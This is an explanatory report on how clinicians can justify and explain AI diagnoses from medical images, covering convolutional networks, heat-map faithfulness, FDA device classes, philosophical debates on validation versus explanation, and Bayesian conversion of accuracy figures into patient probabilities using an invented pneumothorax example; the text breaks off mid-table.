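# Justifying and explaining an AI diagnosis made from a medical image: the evidence a clinician has

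## What a clinician sees when AI reads a medical image

A *diagnostic model* is AI software that takes a medical image and returns a finding, a diagnosis or a score for either. The image may be an X-ray, a CT or MRI scan, an ultrasound picture, a photograph of the skin or a digitised slide of tissue. Hospitals use diagnostic models to move urgent scans up the reading queue, to point out lung nodules or bleeding in the brain, and to help judge whether a lesion looks like cancer. Radiology accounts for about three-quarters of the AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared.

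A clinician still makes the decision about the patient and may later have to defend it to a colleague, to the patient or in court. Saying that the AI flagged the image is a weak defence. A stronger one draws on how often the model is right, how high it scored this patient, which part of the image mattered to the result and how similar cases turned out. Some of this evidence helps show whether the result is correct, some helps show how the model reached it, and some turns out to do neither.

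This report will return to the following invented case. An emergency department X-rays a patient's chest, and a diagnostic model flags the image for pneumothorax, air that has escaped into the space around the lung and can make the lung collapse, with a score of 0.83. The model has a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of patients who have a pneumothorax, and a *specificity* of 90%, meaning that it correctly leaves 90% of patients without one unflagged. The condition appears on about 2% of all emergency X-rays, but on 30% of those from patients with sudden breathlessness after an injury. These figures are made up, but the model's accuracy is realistic. Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, a real product for the same condition, has 88.9% sensitivity and 90.5% specificity, according to a clearance summary the FDA (2026) released in July.

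### From pixels to a flag

The computer stores the X-ray as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Software first resizes the grid to a fixed shape and rescales the brightness values, and the remaining steps are all arithmetic on those values. In a convolutional network, a long-established design for medical images, the computer slides a much smaller grid of numbers, called *weights*, across the image. At each position, it multiplies every weight by the value of the pixel beneath it and adds up the products.

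The small grid might be three by three, with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. The products cancel over an even patch of grey, so the sum is 0. The sum is 3 × (90 − 20) = 210 over a patch where the brightness jumps from 20 on the left to 90 on the right. So this grid responds to vertical edges. This is useful because one sign of a pneumothorax is the lung's edge showing as a thin bright line where no edge should be visible.

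The sums make up a new grid, a map of where the edges are. The network sets the negative values to zero and hands the map to a further layer of weights, which responds to combinations of edges, and so on through many layers. In this way, as Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, describe, the network builds more and more complex features out of raw pixel values. The last layer reduces them to a single number, *z*, and a standard formula squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1:

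score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A *z* of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a *z* of about 1.59 gives the example's 0.83. The formula doesn't guarantee that 83 of 100 patients with this score have a pneumothorax, even though the score looks like a probability.

Other designs process images differently but also produce a label or a number. Vision transformers relate distant parts of an image to one another. Images of tissue slides can contain billions of pixels, so most systems cut them into patches and combine the results.

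An algorithm sets the weights, which typically start out as random numbers. Developers run thousands of labelled X-rays through the network in batches. After each batch, the algorithm works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have brought the scores closer to the labels, and adjusts all the weights a little. Developers never give the network a definition of a lung. Training strengthens the network's response to any pattern in the pixels that helps to predict the label, whether or not a doctor would recognise it as a sign of disease.

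This is why the weights are so hard to interpret. DenseNet121, a network that researchers often use on medical images, has roughly eight million of them. An engineer with access to the model could print out every weight and every multiplication behind the 0.83. The printout would be a complete record of how the model produced the score, but no entry would be labelled "edge of the lung", and a clinician would find nothing in it recognisable as a reason. Even in the three-by-three grid, the −1 on the left means little without the +1 on the right. Forty layers further on, a weight multiplies the result of many earlier sums, and its effect on the score changes from one image to the next.

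Some models are understandable by design. A clinician can follow a small decision tree from top to bottom. Borra and colleagues describe a basic trade-off, since models that simple often cannot handle the detail in a medical image. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), written for radiologists, treats that trade-off as increasingly contested. But it also notes that many of the tools now used in radiology are opaque, so any explanation that comes with them is usually *post hoc*, meaning that a separate procedure produces it after the model has reached its result.

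A score becomes a flag when it passes a *threshold*, a cut-off that somebody has to set. Lowering the threshold catches more sick patients but raises more false alarms, so sensitivity goes up and specificity goes down. Both figures therefore depend on the threshold. To describe a model's performance without choosing a threshold, developers report the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers shorten to AUC. For a model that detects pneumothorax, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with a pneumothorax has a higher score than a randomly chosen X-ray without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

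### Three meanings of "why"

A clinician who sees the flag and asks "why?" may want a *justification*, a good reason to believe that this patient has a pneumothorax. The clinician may instead want an *explanation of the output*, an account of what made the model score this image 0.83. The clinician may also be asking the medical question of what happened in the patient's chest to make the X-ray look as it does.

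Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by passing a tube, called a chest drain, through the chest wall to let the air out, so many archived X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" also show a drain. Models have learned this association. The radiologists' review lists reliance on chest drains among the known *shortcuts*, features that predict the label in the training data without being signs of the disease.

Suppose that such a model flags an injured patient who already has a drain in place. The cause of the model's high score, the cause of the injury and the best reason to believe the flag may all be different. The model gave a high score because of the drain. The injury occurred when a broken rib pierced the patient's lung. The best reason to believe the flag may be a CT scan from ten minutes earlier, which shows air around the lung and which the model never received.

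Suppose the treatment works. The lung has expanded again and the air is gone, but the tube is still visible on the next X-ray. The model flags the patient again, with the same explanation. This time, anyone who knew that explanation would have a good reason to disbelieve the result.

Explanations can have a similar gap. The review distinguishes *faithfulness*, how well an explanation matches the computation the model performed, from *plausibility*, how well it fits what a clinician would expect. If the model's score came from the drain, an overlay highlighting the drain would be faithful but implausible, and an alert radiologist would learn something from it. An overlay highlighting the edge of the lung would be plausible but unfaithful, which the review considers more worrying because it would look exactly like a good explanation. A clinician can judge plausibility by looking at the overlay,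 but judging faithfulness requires somebody to test the explanation against the model.

### What reaches the screen

How much a clinician can ask about an AI diagnosis depends on what the product shows. Some products show only a flag. CXRDetectAI, a chest X-ray product that the FDA cleared in July 2026, labels each examination "critical" or "routine" in the hospital's image viewer. "Critical" means a suspected pneumothorax or pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and the software puts no mark on the original image. Other products show a score next to the finding, such as an 82% likelihood of malignancy.

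Many products also mark a location on the image. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, September 2026) reports the clearance of DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which detects and locates four groups of findings, including pneumothorax. The location may be shown as a box or as a *heat map*, a coloured overlay on the image, and the two are easy to confuse. A box is normally part of the result and marks where the product has located an abnormality, which a radiologist can check by looking. A heat map usually marks the parts of the image that some method credits for the score, so it is a claim about the model. Another kind of display sets the patient's image beside earlier ones that the model treats as similar.

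AI can also present its findings as a written report. The journalist Elise Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, described a feature in development that would draft preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. Harrison.ai is developing similar software, which draws on earlier images, the patient's history and previous reports as well as the new image. The company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), reports that a draft cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. The designation does not permit the company to sell the product, which the company states is investigational and has not been cleared by the FDA. Because a draft report puts findings into sentences, it can read like reasoning even where it gives no reasons.

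The last item a clinician sees is the accuracy sheet, which describes the model rather than the patient. The maker of CXRDetectAI tested it on 839 chest X-rays from outside its training data, 190 of which showed a pneumothorax, and compared its results with the verdict of three radiologists. Sensitivity was 97.4% and specificity 96.8%, which works out to five missed cases and 21 false alarms. The AUROC was 0.979.

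The breakdown by subgroup is often the more useful part. Sensitivity was 91.3% for pneumothoraces smaller than 3 cm, but the test included only 23 of them, so the 95% confidence interval is wide (72.0% to 98.9%). Specificity fell to 89.7% on X-rays that showed medical devices, but the figures don't show whether chest drains contributed to the drop.

### Triage, detection and diagnosis

In the United States, the law partly determines what the display shows. Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR) sorts radiology software into classes by purpose. Four of the classes listed in the eCFR, the continuously updated online edition, are relevant here.

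| Class | What the clinician gets | What the maker must show in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Triage (§ 892.2080) | A notice that an image may need early review | Effective triage, such as a shorter time to review |
| Detection (§ 892.2070) | Marks or highlights on parts of the image that may be abnormal, but no recommended diagnosis | Clinicians read images better with the software |
| Diagnosis (§ 892.2060) | Information about how suspicious for cancer a lesion is | Clinicians read images better with the software |
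| Detection and diagnosis (§ 892.2090) | The presence, location and characteristics of a fracture, lesion or other finding | Clinicians read images better with the software, and any location it shows is accurate |

Under § 892.2080, triage software may not mark a spot in the "original image" or direct the reader to one. It also does not remove any examination from the reading list, and a clinician still reads the unflagged images in the usual way. The entry for triage software in the FDA's *Product Classification* is stricter. It excludes any information from the image analysis beyond triage and notification, which would also exclude a score. The phrase "original image" seems to leave room for a separate file, and CXRDetectAI saves an additional image of the finding next to the X-ray. Its maker nevertheless states that the product is not meant to direct attention to specific portions of an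 image.

The restriction makes sense because triage software only has to get the right X-ray in front of a radiologist sooner, and the radiologist then reads it afresh. But it also means that clinicians may have the least evidence for checking the most urgent flags.

For all four classes, the labelling must describe the intended patients, the situations in which the product may fail, and the detailed test results, broken down by factors such as imaging equipment. The accuracy sheet comes from this requirement. None of the four sections requires a product to show why it gave a particular patient a particular result, though other laws can require an explanation.

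The invented model displays its score of 0.83, so in American terms it is not a triage product. It fits best under detection and diagnosis, where it could also outline the suspected air. If its maker sold the same network as triage software, the score would be hidden and the clinician would see only a flag. The clinician would then have to judge whether to believe the flag from the X-ray, the patient and the accuracy sheet.

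## Deciding whether a proven accuracy record is enough

The emergency doctor in the invented case has a score of 0.83 but doesn't know why the model gave it. Suppose the model did well in large tests, including one on patients at this hospital. Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether the doctor may then rely on the flag. They call opaque models like this one *black boxes*.

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) defines the two main positions. On the *Validation View*, a clinician is justified in using a black box's output if the device has met medicine's safety and reliability standards for drugs and devices. On the *Explanation View*, a clinician is justified only if a post hoc explanation makes clear why the model produced that output.

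Testing is sufficient on the Validation View, while an explanation is necessary on the Explanation View. The two views conflict over a well-tested model that comes without explanations, but they could both be wrong if a good test record is not enough and what is missing is something other than an explanation of the output.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for validation by comparing black-box AI systems with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. Lithium has steadied patients' moods for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors had good reason to prescribe both because patients got better. A randomised controlled trial, which assigns patients to treatments at random, can show that a drug works even when no one can explain how it works.

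Theories can also mislead. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) quotes London's conclusion that when people value explanations above careful testing, patients suffer and progress slows.

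Requiring an explanation may also reduce accuracy. If a hospital replaced a model that detects 90% of pneumothoraces with a more understandable one that detects 85%, it would miss 150 of every 1,000 instead of 100. Hospitals may not always face this choice, though. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, point to recent work in which interpretable models matched the best opaque ones.

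The comparison with drugs has limits. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, note that aspirin works the same way year after year, while many algorithms change as they take in new data. A drug trial usually measures what happens to patients, whereas the maker of CXRDetectAI compared its product with the verdict of three radiologists. That comparison is evidence that the product finds what radiologists find, but not that patients do better. London's argument fully supports only models that have passed tests as demanding as those for drugs.

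### Justification from a reliable process

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) offer a theory of why testing could be enough. It builds on *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight who sees a cup on the table is justified in believing it is there, even without knowing how the retina works. Under their theory, *computational reliabilism*, a clinician is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its results are true most of the time.

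Reliability can't be observed directly, so Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators of it from earlier work on computer simulations. The first is verification and validation, in which developers check the software against known solutions and real data. For the pneumothorax model, the real data could be CT scans taken soon after the X-rays. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of the model. An engineer might change the contrast of an X-ray slightly and see whether the score jumps. The other two are the model's history of successes and failures and the judgement of experts.

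None of this requires looking inside the model. Durán and Jongsma doubt that looking inside would help, because the tool that produces an explanation is itself software. A doctor who sees a heat map has to trust that the colours represent what the model did. Checking the heat-map software would require another explanation, which would itself need checking, and so on.

This argument shows that an explanation needs its own support, but such support may still be available. Suppose someone claims that the model scored an X-ray 0.83 because of a chest drain. An engineer can erase the drain from the image and run the model again. If the score falls to 0.10, but stays high when similar edits are made elsewhere in the image instead, the claim has good support without anyone inspecting the model's internals. A reliabilist can judge explanations, like diagnoses, by their accuracy record.

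Durán and Jongsma also separate justified belief from justified action. In their example, an algorithm predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others, also to be safe, would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can believe the prediction because the algorithm is reliable, but their decision also depends on how they weigh the harms.

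### Objections to reliabilism

A model can become unreliable over time. Véliz and colleagues imagine one that rates how severe a patient's cancer is. It has learned that patients who live near a toxic factory tend to have worse cancers, so it is more likely to rate their cancers as severe when a scan is unclear. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the model still rates these patients the same way, and some have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them. Such overtreatment is hard to notice because a patient who stays well after a harmless tumour is removed looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials, not the four indicators, would reveal it.

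They also doubt that belief and action are so easy to separate. A system that recommends chemotherapy may have a built-in judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and if the system is a black box, neither doctor nor patient can see that judgement. Diagnostic models contain value judgements too. Whoever set the pneumothorax model's threshold decided how many false alarms to accept for each case caught. But the maker can easily disclose this judgement without explaining how the model works, by publishing the threshold and the resulting sensitivity and specificity.

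Another worry is complacency, the tendency to trust automated advice too much. Even if a model is proven to deserve trust, clinicians may still trust it more than it deserves. Véliz and colleagues suggest that transparency might offer some protection but leave the question open, and only trials with clinicians can settle it. They also point out an inconsistency in Durán and Jongsma, who write that their theory does not require transparency but later call transparency necessary for reliability.

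Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, reaffirmed that nobody needs to look inside the algorithm. They added that their list of indicators was never complete, and that a measure of the model's uncertainty could join it. At a minimum, they want doctors to be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good enough. The open list answers the factory example, because a hospital can add repeated checks or a trial. But without a fixed list or any ranking of the indicators, a doctor can't use the theory to decide when the evidence is enough.

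Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, concedes that this problem remains and rejects the idea that accuracy alone makes a model reliable. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, and reported an AUROC of 0.954. When they shuffled the labels and retrained it, the network did no better than chance, which suggested that it had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that its output still gives no good reason to believe that a person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions and cannot be determined from a face. Under the updated theory, reliability therefore also depends on how well a model fits established science and whether it has survived testing and debate by others.

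Medical labels can also be wrong in less dramatic ways. Suppose a hospital's old X-ray reports often miss small pneumothoraces. A model trained on those reports would tend to miss them too, but it would still do well on a test if the answer key came from the same hospital's reports.

An AI system may also be reliable in some places but not in others. Durán cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the judgement of local doctors.

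The philosopher Paul Humphreys has challenged the practice of judging reliability by counting errors. He holds that extreme errors damage a system's reliability however rare they are, as Durán (2025) explains in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. A model that missed a completely collapsed lung once in 10,000 X-rays would lose almost no measured accuracy, but a doctor who knew about that error would have good reason to double-check the other X-rays.

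The most recent revision shifts attention from the software to the person using it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that a belief comes from the computer and the human together. In their example, a robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice takes this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits stays cautious. Similarly, one doctor may read the score of 0.83 as an 83% chance of pneumothorax, while another may know that the score is not a probability. Although both use the same model, only the second doctor forms beliefs reliably.

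Schmidt and Blatt also argue that "reliable enough" depends on what is at stake. They borrow a well-known example about a driver who skips a long queue at the bank on Friday because he remembers that it opens on Saturdays. His memory seems good enough if a mistake would cost him a small fine, but not if a mistake would be disastrous. Philosophers dispute whether the stakes change what he knows. A clinician doesn't have to settle that dispute, because higher stakes clearly change what the driver should check before going home.

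### The patient's claim to a reason

Holm's case for explanation starts from how doctors and patients should make decisions. Evidence-based medicine combines the best research evidence with the clinician's expertise and the patient's values. In *shared decision-making*, the clinician and patient deliberate together using the same information, so the clinician must be able to give the patient what they need to weigh the options.

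Holm illustrates the problem with a case from Bjerring and Busch. An opaque AI system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts, and lists the side effects to expect. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why it ranks this operation above the alternatives. Holm argues that she therefore lacks a central piece of information, and that the doctor is not justified in simply deferring to the system. Holm limits this claim to decisions that doctor and patient make together, and accepts that a good test record may be enough for other decisions.

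Durán and Jongsma instead attribute the problem in such cases to a lack of choice. They would have the system rank several suitable treatments, and have the system or a doctor explain the risks and side effects of each. Doctors would then need to explain what each treatment would mean for the patient, rather than how the algorithm works.

The woman can learn from a list of side effects what she would go through, but not why the larger operation would be better for her. If the reason were an inherited gene variant that raises the risk of cancer in the other breast, she could ask for a second gene test. If it were her age, she might weigh the recommendation differently. She needs a medical reason, and an account of the software would be useful to her only if it included one.

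The example also concerns a choice of treatment, whereas the pneumothorax model is used to detect air around the lung. Once the doctor has confirmed that the air is there, the reasons for and against a chest drain come from medicine, not from the model. Holm's argument applies fully to a diagnostic model when a serious treatment depends on its finding and nobody can confirm that finding another way.

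### Whether the explanation gives the real reason

Even if a patient is owed a reason, a post hoc explanation may not provide it. Holm quotes an objection by Babic and colleagues that such explanations are rationales, and "not necessarily the actual reasons" behind a prediction. Several explanations can fit the same result. If most of the X-rays with a pneumothorax also show a drain, "the model responds to the lung's edge" and "the model responds to the drain" predict much the same scores. A heat map has the further limitation that it highlights a region without giving a reason.

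Many explanations use a simpler model to imitate the original. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that if the simpler model were completely faithful, the original would no longer be a black box and would need no separate explanation. Otherwise, they argue, the explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They would rather have experts verify a system's predictions and certify its performance.

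Holm replies that many scientific explanations simplify. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It treats the molecules as points that do not attract one another, which is true of no real gas. It still explains why heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure inside, because it gets the relationship between pressure and temperature right.

This answers the dilemma well. "The score is high because of the drain" may be true even though it leaves out millions of weights. But the comparison also sets a high standard, because physicists have measured real gases and know that the law works well for air at everyday pressures and badly for a gas close to turning liquid. Holm acknowledges that explanations of AI still have to reach the standard of validated scientific models. Until someone has tested an explanation method on a particular model,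 a clinician should treat the method's explanations as guesses about what that model did.

### Whether doctors meet the same standard

Doctors can't fully explain their own diagnoses either. A radiologist who recognises a pneumothorax within a second can't report how her visual system did it, and the reasons she gives afterwards may be a reconstruction. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists as a standard criticism that demands for explainable AI are ad hoc if human medical decisions are often opaque too. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners without fully understanding how the scanners work.

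This argument works against demanding a complete causal explanation of an output. But the radiologist can still point to the thin bright line of the lung's edge and the absence of lung markings beyond it, and a colleague can look and disagree. Her reason can be a good justification even if something else first caught her eye and the reason poorly explains how she reached the diagnosis.

When a model only flags an image, it gives no evidence about the patient that another person can check. Holding doctors and models to the same standard would mean requiring such evidence in both cases, whoever supplies it. If the model flags a pneumothorax, the doctor can often supply the evidence by reading the X-ray. This is much harder when the model detects something that no human reader can see.

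### Leaving the explanation to an institution

Theunissen and Browning reject both of Holm's views. They argue that neither an accuracy figure nor a heat map means much to clinicians who have no reason to trust the people behind it. Similarly, patients accept a surgical consent form because they already trust medicine's training, licensing and oversight. Theunissen and Browning think clinicians need an *institutional explanation*, an account from those who design and deploy a system of what it is for, how clinicians helped to shape it, where it is uncertain and when it will next be audited.

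A Google system detected diabetic eye disease with about 90% accuracy on sharp, well-lit images. In real clinics, many images were blurred, dark or off-centre. The system often could not read them, and it burdened the nurses who had to use it. The nurses needed someone to have tested the system on photographs like theirs. An explanation of individual results would not have helped.

Another example is a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was correct for the hospital's records, because patients with asthma had received faster and more intensive treatment, but doctors thought it was a blunder. A post hoc explanation would have named asthma as the deciding factor, which was what puzzled them. They needed to know that the predictions assumed the usual treatment for each kind of patient. Using the predictions to judge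 who needed the least care could have done great harm.

Theunissen and Browning also describe a friend of one of them who had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy. A system predicted that another round would make the cancer much less likely to return, and her doctors pressed her to accept. They couldn't tell her how the system had been trained, for which cancers it was most reliable, which factors it had used or when anyone had last evaluated it. Only the factors were specific to her case, so the hospital could have had the other three answers ready.

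Few clinicians have time to investigate every product in this way. Schmidt and Blatt would give the work to certifiers, independent bodies that assess systems against agreed standards. Developers would have to disclose their main design choices, the problems they foresee and what they have done about those problems. The certifiers would also examine how well the intended users work with the system. Clinicians could then rely on the certifiers' verdict much as they rely on a drug regulator's.

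An institutional explanation justifies confidence in a tool, but it does not explain any single output. For example, the hospital may know that the pneumothorax model makes more mistakes on X-rays with medical devices, but someone has to look at a patient's X-ray to notice that it shows a drain.

### What radiologists ask for

In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 residents (doctors training in radiology) at hospitals in one metropolitan area. Forty-two of the 46 said they could not trust AI without explainability. Yet most also said a model without it could have a place in their work if it consistently performed about as well as radiologists.

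The tasks they had in mind may partly explain this. They mostly wanted AI to manage workflow, handle routine diagnostic chores and flag urgent findings, and very few chose help with rare or difficult cases. When judging a model's output, they ranked its performance first, its confidence second and its explanations third. External validation, on patients from other hospitals, mattered to 78%, and prospective validation, on new patients as they arrive, mattered to 74%.

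Explanations mattered most when the model's diagnosis differed from the participant's own. Then 16 of the residents and 10 of the senior radiologists (those with more than ten years' experience) would study the model's explanation. Many of the senior radiologists would also ask a colleague or consult the literature. Only three participants would dismiss the model's diagnosis outright.

Participants used "explainability" broadly. Many included openness about how developers had prepared the data and trained the model, which is closer to an institutional explanation than to a heat map. Among the senior radiologists, 86% wanted the model to use standardised scoring systems such as BI-RADS, which radiologists use to grade breast images. No resident chose this. When explaining their own diagnoses to colleagues, 44 of the 46 participants point to important features of the image.

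The survey was small, and about half the respondents had little experience with machine learning. It records what radiologists want, which may differ from what improves their diagnoses. Still, their answers fit neither of Holm's views well, because they would accept an unexplained model for some work but want reasons when a diagnosis is in dispute.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

How much evidence a clinician needs depends on what the result will lead to and whether anyone can check it first. For the pneumothorax model and similar models, the arguments above suggest the following.

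| What the result would lead to | What the clinician needs |
|---|---|
| The X-ray moves up the reading queue | A test record that fits this hospital's patients and equipment |
| The patient has a CT scan to settle the question | The same record, and a judgement that the scan is worth the radiation and the delay |
| A doctor inserts a chest drain | Signs that a colleague can check, in the patient, on the X-ray or on a CT scan |
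| The patient has major surgery for something only the model detected | An independent test, such as a biopsy, and reasons that the patient can weigh |

In the first two rows, grounds for believing the model are enough, because a radiologist or a scan will soon provide better evidence. The clinician still has to know what the record implies for this kind of patient, because if the disease is rare, a model that is right about most people can be wrong about most of those it flags.

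The lower rows require reasons that other people can examine. Mattioli and Pelillo similarly hold that showing which features raised a score may be enough for telling someone about a risk, but that justifying an intervention requires explaining the mechanism or what would happen if something were different. That explanation has to be about the patient's body, because knowing that the score would fall if the drain were absent from the image doesn't show whether the patient needs a drain.

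In the hardest cases, the doctor has no independent test and no explanation for the result, only a model with an excellent record. Holm would say the doctor must not simply defer to the model. A patient might still sensibly choose to act on the record alone, as patients do with drugs that nobody fully understands. For that to be the patient's own choice, the doctor has to say how often the model has been wrong for similar patients and admit that nobody knows why it reached this result.

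## Turning published accuracy into a probability for one patient

When an AI flags a scan for pneumothorax, the doctor needs to know what share of flagged patients have the condition. An accuracy sheet that lists "90% sensitivity, 90% specificity" doesn't give that share, though a doctor may read it as a 90% chance of pneumothorax. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the AI flags, and the doctor doesn't yet know whether this patient has it. The share of flagged patients who have pneumothorax also depends on the *prior*, which is the probability of the disease before the scan.

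### Counting patients

The doctor looks up the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the hospital uses, estimates the prior, and combines the three numbers with Bayes' rule. The rule is easiest to follow using whole numbers of patients.

Suppose the doctor knows only that this is an emergency patient who has had a chest X-ray. About 2% of these patients have a pneumothorax, or 20 in every 1,000, and the model flags 18 of the 20. It also flags 98 of the 980 patients without one, because a specificity of 90% means it wrongly flags one in ten of them. So 18 of the 116 flags are correct. This share, 15.5%, is the *positive predictive value*, and it is the chance that this patient has a pneumothorax.

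Now suppose the patient became suddenly breathless after an injury, which puts the prior at 30%. Of 1,000 such patients, 300 have a pneumothorax and the model flags 270 of them, along with 70 of the other 700. The chance is now 270 in 340, or 79.4%, although neither the model nor the X-ray has changed. As a formula:

probability after a flag = (sensitivity × prior) / (sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior))

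The same calculation is quicker with odds. The *likelihood ratio* of a flag is how many times more often it occurs in patients with the disease than in patients without it, here 90% divided by 10%, or 9. A prior of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, which multiplied by 9 become 18 to 98. The absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 10% divided by 90%, or about 0.11, which lowers the injured patient's probability from 30% to 4.5%.

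The prior is often the least certain of the three numbers. In *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* (2024), only 0.38% of the emergency department X-rays showed a pneumothorax. At that prior, a flag from the invented model would mean a 3.3% chance of pneumothorax. A hospital can get a better estimate by counting how often its own patients with a given complaint turn out to have the condition. A doctor who can't settle on one prior can try two. Priors of 20% and 40% give probabilities of 69% and 86% after a flag, and if the doctor would order a CT scan in either case, the choice of prior doesn't affect the decision.

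The prior also has to rest on evidence other than the X-ray. A doctor who raises the prior because of a suspicious line on the image, then applies Bayes' rule to the AI's flag, may be counting the same line twice. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, traced 10 of a product's 19 false alarms to folds of skin, which can look like the edge of a collapsed lung. These folds can fool a doctor too, so a doctor's agreement with the flag adds less evidence than an ultrasound or CT scan would.

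Even when specificity is high, many flags are false alarms if the condition is rare. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a product called hChestXR on X-rays from 940 patients in Turkey and Bulgaria. The product found 19 of the 21 pneumothoraces, with a specificity of 98%. It also raised 21 false alarms, so only 19 of its 40 flags (48%) were correct.

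The same counts show why overall accuracy, the share of all patients a model classifies correctly, is a poor guide. HChestXR classified 917 of the 940 patients correctly, or 98%, but software that never flagged a pneumothorax would have classified 919 correctly.

### Why an AUROC is not enough

Developers often report the AUROC most prominently, but it can't be converted into a probability for one patient. It always compares one X-ray that shows a pneumothorax with one that doesn't, so it doesn't reflect how common the condition is. It also covers every threshold, whereas the hospital uses only one.

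Suppose the invented model has an AUROC of about 0.95. The table shows what its flag would mean at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Chance of pneumothorax after a flag, prior 2% | Chance after a flag, prior 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 70% | 6.3% | 58.3% |
| Middle | 90% | 90% | 15.5% | 79.4% |
| High | 60% | 99% | 55.0% | 96.3% |

All six percentages on the right are compatible with the same AUROC. Real products can have a good AUROC and a bad threshold. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reports several authorised devices with a high AUROC but a very low sensitivity or specificity.

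A score just above the threshold and a score near 1 produce the same flag. The 79.4% is an average over all flagged patients with that prior, so a patient's exact score may justify a higher or lower figure.

### Which group does the patient belong to?

The injured patient belongs to both the group with a 2% prior and the group with a 30% prior. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such groups the *reference class problem*. *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) explains that the problem arises whenever someone applies statistics to an individual, because the individual belongs to several classes and the evidence may differ between them.

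Choosing between a prior of 2% and one of 30% is easy, because the injury and the breathlessness clearly matter. But the patient may also be 70 years old, lying down, and imaged with a portable scanner that the developer never tested the model on. Each of these facts can change both the prior and the model's error rate.

Badly injured patients often have to be X-rayed on their backs, where free air is harder to see. Nakamura and colleagues tested Fujifilm's CXR-AID on such X-rays, using CT scans to establish who had a pneumothorax. Sensitivity was 61.0% and specificity 94.3%, counting each side of the chest separately. If the invented model performed like this in injured patients, at a prior of 30% a flag would still mean about an 82% chance of pneumothorax, but the chance without a flag would be 15% instead of 4.5%. A doctor who relied on the general accuracy figures would therefore estimate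 the risk about right in flagged patients but greatly underestimate it in the others.

A narrower group of patients is more relevant but supplies fewer cases, and the narrowest group, this patient alone, has no record. A reasonable compromise is to use the narrowest group that has enough tested patients and is defined by a feature that plausibly affects the result. CXRDetectAI, the triage product with 97.4% sensitivity, has a specificity of 96.8% overall but 89.7% on X-rays that show medical devices. At a prior of 2%, a flagged patient has about a 38% chance of having the condition based on the overall specificity, but about 16% if the X-ray shows a device and sensitivity stays the same. A doctor who can see a tube on the X-ray should use the lower figure.

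A doctor cannot use some groups in this way because whether the patient belongs to them is part of what the doctor is trying to find out. CXR-AID detected 97.4% of pneumothoraces more than 35 mm deep on CT but only 44.9% of smaller ones. Before a CT scan, nobody knows which figure applies. The breakdown is still useful when the model does not flag a pneumothorax, because a large one is then unlikely while a small one remains quite possible.

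*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) separates the problem of finding one person's probability from the problem of making predictions about many people at once. A hospital can make progress on the second problem by taking all the patients to whom its doctors assigned a chance of about 80%, checking whether about 80% of them had the disease, and repeating the check for older patients or for one ward. These checks would not show that 80% was the uniquely correct figure for any one patient.

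### Failures hidden in an average

Suppose the developer of the invented model tested it on 200 patients with a pneumothorax and published the bottom row of this table.

| Position for the X-ray | Patients with a pneumothorax | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
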